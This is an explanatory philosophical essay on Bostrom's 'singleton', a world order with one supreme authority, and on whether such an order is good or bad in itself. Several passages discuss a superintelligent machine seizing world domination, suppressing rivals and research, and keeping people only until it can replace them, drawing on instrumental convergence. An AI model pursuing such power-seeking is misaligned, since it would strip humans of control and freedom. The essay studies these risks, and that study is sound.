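# Is a singleton good or bad? The value of a world order with a single highest authority

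## What a singleton is

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that no internal or external rival can displace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the term by 1998 in discussions of humanity's long-run future. He took it from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Earth has never had a singleton. Nearly two hundred states each claim final authority over their own territory, and no body above them can overrule them all. People who write about the far future care about the concept because a civilisation with one top authority might develop quite differently from one with many. They disagree on whether that would be better.

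In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom gives the top agency two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency has these powers even if it doesn't use them, for example if it could set everyone's taxes but chooses not to. This matters for some of the odder cases below.

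According to Bostrom, all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. A coordination problem is a situation in which each party, acting on its own interest, helps bring about a result that all of them like less than another they could have reached together. Two states may each feel safer with more missiles, whatever the other does. Both build, neither gains on the other, and both have paid for it. A promise to stop is worth little if neither state can check on the other or punish a breach, whereas an authority above both could do the checking and the punishing. A world that lacks such an authority, because several independent powers share the highest level, is a multipolar world. (Scholars of international relations often use "multipolar" more narrowly and call the Cold War bipolar. In the literature on singletons two superpowers are enough.)

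### How the definition developed

Bostrom first defined a singleton more simply, without reference to taxes or territory, as a power that faces no external competition, so that only physical nature and its own standards constrain what it does. In a September 1998 mailing-list post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, attributed to Bostrom the notion of a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom (1998) replied in *Re: List of Zone Barriers* that the label could mislead, because a singleton could have any amount of competition within it.

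In November 1998, in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition. He added that a singleton need not have a unified mind and that the concept had more to do with global efficiency, though he left open the question "efficient for what?". He illustrated this with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which rival colonists burn up the resources of space in a race to settle it first. Bostrom held that this race could not happen under a singleton because it is wasteful overall.

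The term next appeared in an appendix to Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*. Bostrom defines an existential risk there as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to drastically and permanently limit what that life could become. He considers a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years a horror but not an existential disaster, because humanity could recover from it, though a similar empire that nobody could ever overthrow might well be one. The appendix concerns a slower danger, that competition among future minds could eliminate ways of life that people value. A society could protect those ways of life only if no other society were free to outcompete it, which requires a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation. Bostrom called such an organisation a singleton.

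Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) changed the definition again. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of one chapter for an online reading group, gives the book's wording as a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. In the 2006 note, the ability to solve such problems was a trait that all singletons turned out to share. In the book it is part of the definition, which no longer mentions taxation or territory. This allows stranger arrangements, and Bostrom's own list in the book includes an alien overlord. The book does not use the term quite uniformly, though. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of the following chapter, "singleton" there means being internally coordinated and having no opponents, which is close to Bostrom's original definition from 1998.

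Some later writers have narrowed the term. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson 2023), which is about the future of war, uses it for an artificial intelligence that could take over central decisions for whole organisations or societies. Such an AI would be one kind of singleton in Bostrom's sense if the society were the whole world, but not if it ran a single army or company while others remained independent of it.

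### The forms it could take

Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. He also includes a "transcending upload", a human mind that runs on a computer, becomes superintelligent through enhancement and then achieves world domination.

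Bostrom also describes two forms with no ruler. One is convergence, in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Those values, together with everyone who holds them, would then be the "agency" in his broad sense of the word.

The other he describes is a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to give preferential treatment to others who follow it. While followers are few, this makes little difference to anybody else. Once enough agents have joined, and if they can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, staying outside becomes a disadvantage and the holdouts have a selfish reason to adopt the code too. It may then become universal. The code must also prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society, which a universal rule of politeness would not do.

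These cases stretch the ordinary meaning of "agency" quite far. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on singletons, says that humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent, which seems the most workable reading. The moral code fits it fairly well, because its followers' treatment of outsiders is a means of defence against challengers. Convergence is more doubtful. If one culture later drifted away from the common values, agreement among the rest would not stop it unless they acted together against it and were able to win. So shared values create a singleton only if the people who share them would also defend the order and have the means to do so.

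A singleton in any of these forms can be internally diverse. In the 2006 note, Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democratic state, which contains a great variety of people pursuing different ends, and he allows that the inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion site where many of these debates took place, likewise describes a singleton that permits diverse forms of organisation within strict limits. The entry also mentions that a singleton might support no civilisation at all and destroy the existing one on coming to power.

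Bostrom also suggests that a singleton in the form of a superintelligent machine could be almost undetectable in everyday life. It might enforce only certain background conditions, such as basic security. It might even use evolutionary methods to increase the diversity of the society inside it, if that served its goals. He warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a tendency to micromanage, though some would.

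### Hard cases

The table shows how demanding the definition is by applying it to four borderline cases. It uses the 2006 version, which requires one agency at the top with the two powers.

| Case | One agency at the highest level | Can stop any threat to its supremacy | Effective control of its domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United Nations | No | No | No |
| A dominant superpower | No | No | Only in its own territory |
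| A world government with independent space colonies in reach | No | Perhaps threats from Earth, but not all threats from the colonies | Yes, on Earth |
| A body that controls only the most dangerous technologies | Only if it can overrule states | Yes, if nobody could challenge it by other means | Only if it could reach beyond those technologies |

Bostrom counts the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government. Even "limited" world government overstates the UN's power, because final authority stays with the states. The UN Security Council can issue binding decisions on peace and security, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and the UN depends on its members for troops and money.

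A superpower can have a very large lead without being a singleton. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but other states went on governing themselves, and one of them, the Soviet Union, built its own bomb. Readers who commented on Grace's summary disputed what the United States could have done with its weapons, a question nobody can settle. One suggested that it could have come to dominate the world by attacking Soviet cities early and quickly resupplying its bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. A third doubted that the United States could have kept its domination even if it had won it.

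Bostrom says that a world government on Earth is not a singleton if there are independent colonies or alien civilisations within reach. He also allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, so long as they are too far apart to affect one another. Other powers therefore matter only if they are within reach. A government could rule everyone on Earth and still not be a singleton because of an independent settlement on Mars, while an unreachable empire in another galaxy would make no difference.

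The colonies must be independent, however, and it is not always obvious when they are. In another exchange under Grace's summary, one commenter argued that an artificial intelligence could never be sure of being the only one, because others might survive quietly in some niche or leave at close to the speed of light. A second replied that it only had to watch the others and step in if any grew too powerful. The reply seems right about the definition, which rules out rivals but allows any number of other agents. Colonies that Earth could disarm whenever it chose would therefore not be independent, even if they had a great deal of freedom. Agents that flee stop mattering only if they can never return as a threat.

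A body that controls dangerous technologies is the hardest of the four to classify. Such an agency might hold every nuclear weapon, inspect every laboratory able to make a deadly virus, and leave all other business to states. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed part of this. It would have placed nuclear technology under a multilateral organisation connected to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union refused it. Whether such an agency was a singleton would depend on what it could do beyond its official task. If it could impose taxes and redraw borders but chose not to, it would count, like Bostrom's nearly invisible machine. If it had the means to control only weapons and laboratories, states would keep final authority over taxes and territory, and it would fail the 2006 definition. It would also fail the 2014 wording, since it could not solve all major global coordination problems.

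One of Grace's commenters proposed a less strict reading, in which a singleton could be a specialist able only to hold evolutionary pressures in check, and claimed that this was the original intent of the concept. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher in the same discussion, answered that he was not even sure what such a limited singleton would be. The 2002 appendix gives the specialist reading some support, because Bostrom introduces the term there to discuss the control of evolution. But he also describes the singleton there as the only independent agent at the highest level, and that description is hard to apply to a specialist that other powers could overrule on everything else.

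### World government, decisive advantage and the singleton hypothesis

A world government is a political authority over all of humanity. It is one possible form of singleton, but a universal moral code could also be one, without any government. A world government would not be a singleton if a determined alliance of provinces could break it up, regardless of its constitution.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other means large enough to achieve complete world domination. A project could use this advantage to form a singleton, so Grace's summary covers first whether a project will gain it and then whether the project will use it that way. A group might decline to do so for moral reasons or because the attempt looked too risky. A singleton could also form without anyone having a decisive strategic advantage, for instance if states gradually agreed to create an authority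 above themselves.

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls the question open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. He first extrapolates from a long historical trend towards higher levels of social organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also thinks better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and artificial intelligence might all make a singleton easier to form, although wider use of cryptography could hinder the strongly centralised kinds. A single agency might gain a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) and use it to stop others from catching up. Support could also grow gradually if people came to see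 that only a singleton would solve certain coordination problems. A catastrophe could speed this up, as two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Once formed, a singleton with good enough security technology might be stable for ever.

The word "eventually" makes the forecast easier to defend than its 1998 version, the "singleton thesis", which held that a permanent singleton would form in the non-distant future. Even a small chance adds up over enough time. If, for illustration, each century brought an independent 1% chance that a singleton would form, the probability of at least one forming within *n* centuries would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% after a hundred centuries and over 99% after five hundred. This assumes that the chance stays constant, but it might not, because humanity could die out first or spread so far across space that no single agency could ever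 unite it.

*Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website, argues that multipolar worlds can become singletons but that singletons are always stable, because an established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress any agent of similar power. Bostrom says only that a singleton might be perpetually stable. His more cautious claim looks wiser, because a singleton that can stop every threat today might not be able to in ten thousand years, and an agency made up of many people could split.

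The hypothesis is a forecast, so someone can accept it without wanting a singleton. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom lists a repressive global regime that cannot be overthrown as a possible existential disaster, but he also warns in the appendix that the lack of a singleton could lead to a different kind of disaster.

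## The argument that a singleton is neither good nor bad in itself

Bostrom writes in the 2006 note that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". He gives no separate argument for this, but the rest of the note and his earlier posts supply the parts of one:

1. All singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems.
2. That ability can serve many different goals.
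3. What the ability is worth depends on the goals it serves.
4. So the fact that a world order is a singleton does not settle whether it is good or bad.

The conclusion is the neutrality claim, the claim that being a singleton does not by itself make a world order good or bad.

The second premise goes back to Bostrom's post of November 1998, where he left open the question "efficient for what?". He wrote that a singleton could adopt any of a large number of global goals, and the one he mentioned was to let humans and posthumans (the much-altered descendants humans might have) pursue their own goals without coercion. Hanson's race to colonise space shows how efficiency can be independent of any particular goal, because the race wastes resources that could serve any purpose. A singleton would prevent the race whether it wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people or with statues.

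The choice of goal still matters. In the same post, Bostrom disagreed with Yudkowsky, who by Bostrom's account thought the world could take care of itself after the singularity (roughly, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence). Bostrom thought several futures might be possible and that human choices before the singularity might decide between them. He wanted people to work out what the possibilities were so they could try to bring about the one they liked best.

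An ability to solve coordination problems can serve a bad goal. By definition, all the parties to such a problem prefer its solution, but the solution may harm people who are not parties to it. Suppose that the rulers of every state would like to tax their subjects more heavily, but each fears that the subjects would emigrate. An authority above the rulers could solve this coordination problem by banning emigration everywhere, which would harm the subjects. The authority could also use the inspectors and police who hold states to a disarmament treaty to impose an arrangement that no state wanted.

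The argument is weakest in its first line, which says that singletons have one thing in common. By Bostrom's definition, they also share the power to prevent any threat to their supremacy. If that power were good or bad in itself, the conclusion would fail even if everything about coordination were correct. Some philosophers think it is bad to live under a power that nobody could ever resist, however kindly it behaves. So the argument must also assume that nothing else all singletons share is good or bad in itself.

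### Final, instrumental and conditional value

Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure. If asked what is good about pleasure, many people would reply that it just is good, meaning that they consider it good for its own sake.

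G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing has value in itself by imagining it in complete isolation and asking whether it would still be good. To apply this test to a singleton, we can imagine a universe that contains only an unconscious machine, which has destroyed every living thing and which no rival could ever displace. The machine is a singleton, but most people would find it hard to say what was good about that universe once the killing was over. It is also hard to say what would be bad about the machine's supremacy, as opposed to what it did to gain it. This is some evidence that supremacy has no value when nobody lives under it, but it is much weaker evidence about supremacy over people.

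Moore's test also misses anything whose value depends on its surroundings. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers had confused the distinction between ends and means, or final and instrumental goods, with the distinction between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from some other source. Once we separate these, something can be good for its own sake because of its relation to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Alone in the universe it would be an ordinary pen, but its history may make it worth keeping for its own sake, even if nobody ever writes with it again.

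Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the separation but corrects part of it. Korsgaard had treated instrumental value as a matter of how people value things. Langton replies that things can also have it without anyone noticing, as penicillin did for thousands of years before its discovery. The correction matters for singletons because Bostrom's nearly undetectable machine could do a great deal of good or harm to people who never knew it existed.

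Some things are valuable only under certain conditions. As Langton reads Immanuel Kant, everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but happiness is good only when a good will accompanies it, chiefly because only then does the person deserve it. Thomas Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) discusses the similar view that pleasure has value only if the person who feels it is virtuous. Whether such goodness counts as intrinsic depends on how strictly one uses the word. In the strict sense, a state's intrinsic goodness can't depend on its relations to anything else. In a looser sense, a state's intrinsic goodness is whatever portion of the world's goodness is located in that state, even if that goodness depends on other things.

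A singleton could have conditional value too. Someone might believe that the political unity of humanity is good for its own sake, but only if people freely agreed to it. On this view, a world republic that every nation had voted to join would have a value that a conqueror's empire lacked, even if both kept the peace equally well and treated everyone the same from then on. This extra value would be final, because it wouldn't come from the republic's effects. But being a singleton couldn't be its source, because the empire is also a singleton. Someone who held this view could therefore accept the neutrality claim and still deny that a singleton's value is only instrumental.

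Calling a singleton an instrument doesn't quite settle whether it is valuable only as a means. Korsgaard noted that people value some luxurious instruments for their own sake, on condition that they are useful. A world order that had prevented war for a thousand years might come to have this kind of value, as some people now feel an old constitution does.

### Three readings of the neutrality claim

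The neutrality claim can mean at least three things, and people who agree with one of them may not agree with the others.

The claim that a singleton is neither good nor bad in itself can mean that the definition of a singleton implies no verdict on its value. This is true but shows very little, because a definition can omit a verdict that applies to everything that fits it. We could define slavery as the legal ownership of one person by another, without praise or blame, and slavery would still be wrong wherever it existed.

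The claim that a singleton is neither good nor bad in itself can also mean that its value is wholly instrumental, depending only on what it brings about. This is a moral position and needs a moral argument. Someone who values freely chosen unity in itself, or who objects to irresistible power as such, rejects it without misunderstanding the word "singleton". Bostrom's remarks on goals and efficiency make the instrumental view natural, but they don't prove it, because he doesn't consider whether supremacy might matter apart from its results.

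Finally, neither the point about the concept nor the instrumental view implies that good and bad singletons would cancel out on average, though "good, bad, or neutral" might be read that way. A kitchen knife has only instrumental value, and the concept of a knife implies no verdict, yet kitchen knives do far more good than harm because people mostly cook with them. If each kind of singleton *i* has probability *pᵢ* and value *vᵢ*, the average value is the sum of *pᵢvᵢ*. Suppose a good singleton is worth 10, a neutral one 0 and a bad one −10. If all three are equally likely, the average is 0. If the bad kind has a probability of 60% and the others 20% each, the average is −4. If all three are equally likely but the bad kind is worth −40, the average is −10. A singleton's value could be wholly instrumental in all three cases.

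Bostrom can't have meant that singletons are neutral on average, at least not the ones that careless AI builders might create. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out the main argument of his 2014 book. One of its premises is the orthogonality thesis, which states that an intelligent system's capability does not determine its final goals. This closely resembles the neutrality claim, since both separate power from purpose. Yet the argument's conclusion is that human extinction is a plausible default outcome of an explosion in machine intelligence. If most possible goals are incompatible with human survival, a power that could serve any goal is dangerous, even though it is not bad in itself.

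The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* similarly argues that carrying out human values in the future seems to require a singleton, but that even a singleton may not carry them out. Many AI systems that people might naively build would pursue objectives that people find pointless, and people who kept control might fail to preserve their goals as they modified themselves. So a singleton could be necessary for the best outcomes and still make bad outcomes more likely than good ones.

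"Good, bad, or neutral" is therefore best read as describing a range of cases. Wild mushrooms, similarly, can be nourishing, poisonous or neither, but that is no reason to expect a given mushroom to be harmless. Only some singletons in the range would be neutral, such as one whose gains from coordination exactly equalled the losses from its extra layers of bureaucracy. Bostrom expects some types of singleton to have such losses. When he gives reasons for wanting a singleton, he adds in brackets that he means one "of a good type".

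### Two singletons with the same powers

Suppose two singletons have the same powers. Each can find any hidden weapon, defeat any revolt, set any tax and redraw any border. One protects its inhabitants' freedom to pursue their own ends, a goal Bostrom mentioned in 1998. The other tries to last as long as possible.

People living under one of these two singletons might not be able to tell for a long time which one it was. Both would prevent nuclear war, since a war would kill the people whose freedom one singleton protects and might remove the other from power. Both would watch for engineered plagues. Both would also resist a coup, because a singleton that has lost power can't protect anybody's freedom. But the freedom-protecting singleton stays in power in order to protect freedom, while the other has no goal beyond staying in power.

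The two singletons would start to behave differently when freedom and duration conflicted. If some inhabitants wanted to settle a distant star, the freedom-protecting singleton would probably let them go, perhaps with safeguards against their attacking anyone. The duration-maximising singleton would have a strong reason to stop them, because a colony might grow into a rival. It would have the same reason to suppress research that might help a challenger, even if that research could also cure diseases. If the inhabitants voted peacefully to replace the singleton with a loose federation, the freedom-protecting singleton would have at least some reason to step down, while the duration-maximising one would have none. It would also have no lasting reason to keep people alive, and might treat them well only until machines could replace them.

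So the same powers can lead to a society of free people or to an empty planet occupied only by a secure machine. This is good evidence that a singleton's goals matter enormously, as the neutrality claim would lead us to expect. It is weaker evidence that a singleton's worth is wholly instrumental. The example changes the goals but not the powers, so it can't show whether the powers have any value of their own. To find that out, we would have to compare two worlds in which the same things happened to the inhabitants but only one had a supreme power. A critic of irresistible power could agree that the duration-maximising singleton is much worse than the one that leads to a free society, and still think the second one's power counts against it.

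### Competence and wisdom without good aims

In the blog post *Beware Competent World Govt*, Robin Hanson gives a reason to doubt that a well-run singleton must be better than a badly run one. The post concerns futarchy, a form of government Hanson invented, in which people choose goals democratically and betting markets estimate which policies would best achieve them. A year earlier, he had imagined a world government, or at least a very large regional one, that used futarchy to pursue some widely shared sacred goal, measured over the long term. If achieving the goal required civilisation to survive, such a government might be able to prevent a collapse.

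In the later post he admits he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values. He had long worried that a world government might rot, destroy its own civilisation or forbid the colonisation of space. But he thought existing forms of government were poorly suited to running a whole world. They seem to become less competent and less accountable as they grow, people would resist them as illegitimate, and a world government of that kind probably wouldn't last long. Their incompetence therefore gave some protection, and futarchy might remove it.

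Hanson's example of a bad goal sounds harmless. A futarchy might aim to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents pleased. He thinks it could become very good at preventing rivals from arising, while cultural drift (a slow, uncorrected change in customs and values) led a comfortable humanity to dwindle towards extinction. This danger is harder to recognise than an ordinary tyranny because the residents need not be miserable or oppressed, and might like their government and vote for its goal again.

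In a crude model of Hanson's point, the value of a government's rule is *c* × *g*, where *g* is the value of its goal, positive or negative, and *c* is its competence at achieving that goal. Doubling its competence then doubles the benefit when *g* is positive and doubles the harm when *g* is negative. The model is too simple, because incompetence can also do harm. A clumsy world government might release a plague from one of its laboratories, whether its aims were excellent or tyrannical. But the model does explain why Hanson could regard the same institution as a possible route to the stars and to extinction. His scenario is speculative, since no country has ever been governed by futarchy, but the argument would apply to any method that made a world government much better at achieving its goals.

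In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the phrase "wise singleton" to define a threshold of capability. A set of capabilities is above the threshold if a wise singleton that had them could take over much of the accessible universe. As *Superintelligence 8* explains, "wise" here means patient and savvy about existential risks, though a reader could mistake it for a claim that singletons are good. The threshold seems low, and human intelligence already passes it. By the same summary's estimate, the matter and energy within reach could support computation equivalent to at least about 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives (human minds running on computers).

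In everyday speech, a wise ruler has good judgement about what is worth doing, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require that. The duration-maximising singleton might well be the wisest of all in his sense, because it would plan over millions of years and take no needless risks. It could guard carefully against asteroids, plagues and war and still be an existential disaster itself, if it permanently limited what its inhabitants could become. The figure of 10⁵⁸ lives measures how much a wise singleton could do, but not whether it would create any of those lives or whether they would be worth living.

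Korsgaard also distinguishes between being good of its kind and being a good kind of thing. Something is good of its kind if it has the virtues appropriate to things of that kind, whereas we might call friendship or health a good kind of thing. Hanson's efficient futarchy and Bostrom's wise singleton are both good of their kind, because they are very capable of what singletons do. That leaves open whether a singleton is a good kind of thing for a civilisation to have.

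### The comparison with technology

The LessWrong entry on singletons describes a singleton as good or bad depending on its use, like "any technological advancement". According to the entry, a singleton would provide strong stability but could restrict personal freedoms, and it would end an arms race but also remove the choice between ruling systems.

These pairs don't fit the comparison very well. Whether a singleton restricts freedom depends on what it does, which is presumably why the entry uses "could" there. But any singleton, whatever its goal, ends the choice between ruling systems, at least at the highest level. A tolerant singleton might let people move among a thousand provinces with different constitutions, but they couldn't leave the singleton itself. If that choice is worth having, losing it is a drawback of every singleton, though the good a singleton does may outweigh it.

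According to the view that technology is neutral, only the uses of a technology are good or bad. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* introduces this view with the example of a knife, which someone can use to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. Miller reports that philosophers of technology widely reject the view, although it remains common among the public and people who develop technology. The philosopher Heyndels considers Joseph Pitt its clearest explicit defender.

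Pitt (2014), in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", claims that technological artefacts do not have or contain values. On Miller's reconstruction, Pitt argues that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, we should be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts, and we can't. Pitt considers the story that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches so that buses carrying Black passengers couldn't reach them, which supposedly happened but which other scholars dispute. Pitt asks where the racism is in the plans, and finds only a number for the height of the bridge, among many other numbers. He thinks values are endorsements that motivate people, so we should look for them in Moses rather than in the bridges.

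Miller answers that a value can be present without being easy to see. Many people never notice that the bars dividing a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it, which is partly why the bars work so well. Under the test he proposes for finding such values, an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a function laden with that value effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

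We can apply a version of this test to singletons, with powers and institutions in place of physical features. The power to stop any challenger would serve a tyrant, but it also has a reasonable justification, because a singleton that protected freedom would need it too. So the power alone doesn't show that every singleton is tyrannical. A rule that only one family's descendants may ever govern would be different, because it is hard to see what reasonable justification it could have. This result fits Winner's distinction, as Miller describes it, between objectionable features of a whole type of technology and those of particular examples. On this test, some singletons would have bad values built into them, but singletons in general would not.

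Pitt's defence also gives the neutrality claim only limited support. Miller confines the debate to artificial objects that people design to perform functions and leaves out comprehensive systems such as a state bureaucracy or a city. Most of the singletons on Bostrom's list are closer to a bureaucracy than to a knife. A knife also has no aims, so a cook can use it after a murderer has. A singleton is a decision-making agency, and its aims, or those of the people who run it, are part of what makes it the particular singleton it is. Nobody outside could put it to a better use, because it can defeat anyone who tries. Singletons may therefore be neutral as a category, but no actual singleton would be a neutral tool. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) contrasts guns with autonomous weapons, which can kill people by themselves. The autonomous weapon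 is the better comparison for a singleton, especially for one that is a machine.

### Whether the powers favour some uses

A technology can make some results more likely than others even if it contains no values. The IEET essay makes this point about guns, which may not kill people by themselves but make a particular kind of killing much more likely. *On Guns and other Devices* adds that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly.

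The political theorist Langdon Winner went further in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, arguing that some technologies require a particular political arrangement, while others are only strongly compatible with one. An online discussion of the essay, which has the same title, gives his main examples. He thought the atom bomb was so deadly that it required a centralised, rigidly hierarchical chain of command. Solar power fits well with democracy, because communities can run small installations themselves, but it doesn't require democracy. Plutonium, which terrorists or thieves might steal, falls between these. Russell Ayres warned in a 1975 study that recycling it widely would create pressure to remove the traditional checks on executive power.

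Any singleton needs a way to learn of threats and a way to stop them. Even a universal moral code, which has no ruler, depends on its followers to watch one another and act against people who break it. How closely a singleton must watch people depends on what it takes to make a weapon that could overthrow it. Inspecting large factories might be enough if such a weapon could be made only there, but if someone could make one in a kitchen, the singleton would have to know what went on in kitchens. Whether a singleton could allow much privacy would therefore depend partly on physics and biology, whatever its rulers preferred.

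Winner also distinguished the conditions a technology needs for its own operation from those it imposes on the society around it. A bomb's chain of command can be strictly hierarchical while the country that owns the bomb remains democratic. A singleton might work similarly, with an elected assembly directing a security service run like an army. This would be harder to maintain than in a country today, because the security service would have to be able to defeat every possible challenger to the world order, and the assembly would have to prevent the service itself from becoming a challenger.

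The powers in Bostrom's definition guarantee that a singleton can keep itself in power, but they guarantee very little else. The duration-maximising singleton therefore has most of what it needs as soon as it exists. The freedom-protecting one needs those powers too, but it must also understand what freedom requires and have enough restraint not to use a weapons-detection network to find its critics, which would take almost no extra effort once the network exists. Staying in power also helps with nearly any other goal, so we should expect singletons with very different aims to spend some effort on it. This is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue some of the same means.

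Another consideration favors singletons in general. A nuclear war within a singleton's own territory would serve hardly any goal, so singletons with very different aims would probably prevent one. In this respect, people living under a mediocre or even fairly bad singleton might be safer than people are now.

It is harder to say whether holding such powers would also change the holder's aims. Miller quotes Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx and felt that it had turned him into a superhero. Canada became sure that he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. The two accounts suggest that a weapon's effect depends a good deal on the person and the setting. They are poor evidence about governments and worse evidence about machines,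 because power might not affect a machine's goals the way it affects a person's.

These tendencies are all compatible with the neutrality claim, because they concern what a singleton is likely to do, not its value in itself. They do count against confidently assuming that good and bad uses are equally likely. Winner's stronger category, the things a technology requires, is a bigger problem for the claim. A singleton requires the ability to defeat everyone who might challenge it, including people with good reasons to do so. If it is bad in itself for anyone to have that ability over everyone else, then every singleton is bad in at least one respect, which good aims can outweigh but not remove.

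## Arguments that a single highest authority is good or bad in itself

Some philosophers would object to a singleton even if it always used its power well. Others think a common authority over everyone would be good in some way even if it never prevented a war. If either group is right about all singletons, the neutrality claim is false.

Two of Bostrom's examples can test these arguments. One is the nearly invisible machine, which we can suppose is benevolent and rarely steps in. The other is the democratic world republic, whose citizens can change its policy. An argument about singletons as such should apply to both. If it applies to the machine but not to the republic, it is about some other feature of the machine, most likely its lack of accountability.

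### Freedom under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. He says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when the powerful party can interfere or not as it likes, and nothing forces it to consider the weaker party's interests as the weaker party judges them. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, the absence of any such power. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes his comparison with a doorkeeper. Even if every door is open now, a person is unfree if a doorkeeper could close one whenever he liked and lose almost nothing by it.

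Turned against singletons, the argument would run:

1. People are unfree to the extent that someone can interfere in their choices at will.
2. Being unfree in this way is bad in itself, whatever the powerful party actually does.
3. A singleton can interfere at will in the choices of everyone in its domain.
4. So every singleton is bad in at least one respect.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues, roughly, that people would be the pets of a superintelligent machine, however friendly it was. This would be true even if the machine interfered only for their good, since a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, or if it asked people what they wanted and then did it. In Sparrow's view, a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can check it when it fails to convince them. Their ultimate check, he argues, is the capacity to overthrow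 it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

Sparrow admits that a machine certain never to want to harm anyone pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he holds that people would still be unfree, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, only a machine incapable of acting against human interests would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build one, and he points out that its fixed idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own.

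If the nearly invisible machine wrongs people, it does so just by having power over them. That makes it a purer test, because some of the harms Sparrow describes depend on people knowing about their master. He expects them to pander to it, as cats and dogs do to their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying how it will react. He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without bowing and scraping. The eyeball test is good evidence only if people have an accurate sense of where they stand, and people who have never heard of the machine don't.

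We can therefore compare the machine's world with one where the same things happen to everyone but there is no such machine. Pettit's account implies that people in the machine's world are less free. Someone who thinks of freedom as the absence of interference, as some of Pettit's critics do, would say that they have lost no freedom so far and only risk losing it. Intuitions about the case are not very firm. Part of the unease about the machine probably comes from doubting that it would stay benevolent. That is a worry about what it might do, not an objection to its power in itself.

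In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but thinks this might not be so bad. An all-powerful God could also interfere in anyone's choices, and no human could remove God from power, so Sparrow's reasoning seems to imply that we should want God not to exist. That would surprise many people who find Pettit's account attractive. Luck then imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation. A machine that can never act against human interests would let this happen, but one that can would stop it. He concludes that people should want to be optimally rather than maximally free, with something able to stop them for the right reasons. He compares this to Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive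 children of the care and intimacy they need.

The story about the aliens shows that irresistible power can be worth having, but not that it has no drawbacks. Luck says we must weigh the good that interference does against the loss of freedom. Someone who thinks domination is bad in itself can agree, since that view implies only that a singleton is bad in one respect. The comparison with parents is also limited, because children outgrow their parents' authority, but a singleton's subjects might remain under its authority permanently. Luck admits that adults differ from children, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call his approach highly problematic if people understand how the machine works and even more so if they don't.

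The world republic does better, because Pettit doesn't count all interference as domination. In his view, laws leave citizens free if the government has to track their interests and they can effectively contest its decisions, with every interest and idea open to challenge from every part of society. But if citizens also need the capacity to overthrow their government, as Sparrow says, it is hard to see how they could be free under a power that can defeat every internal threat.

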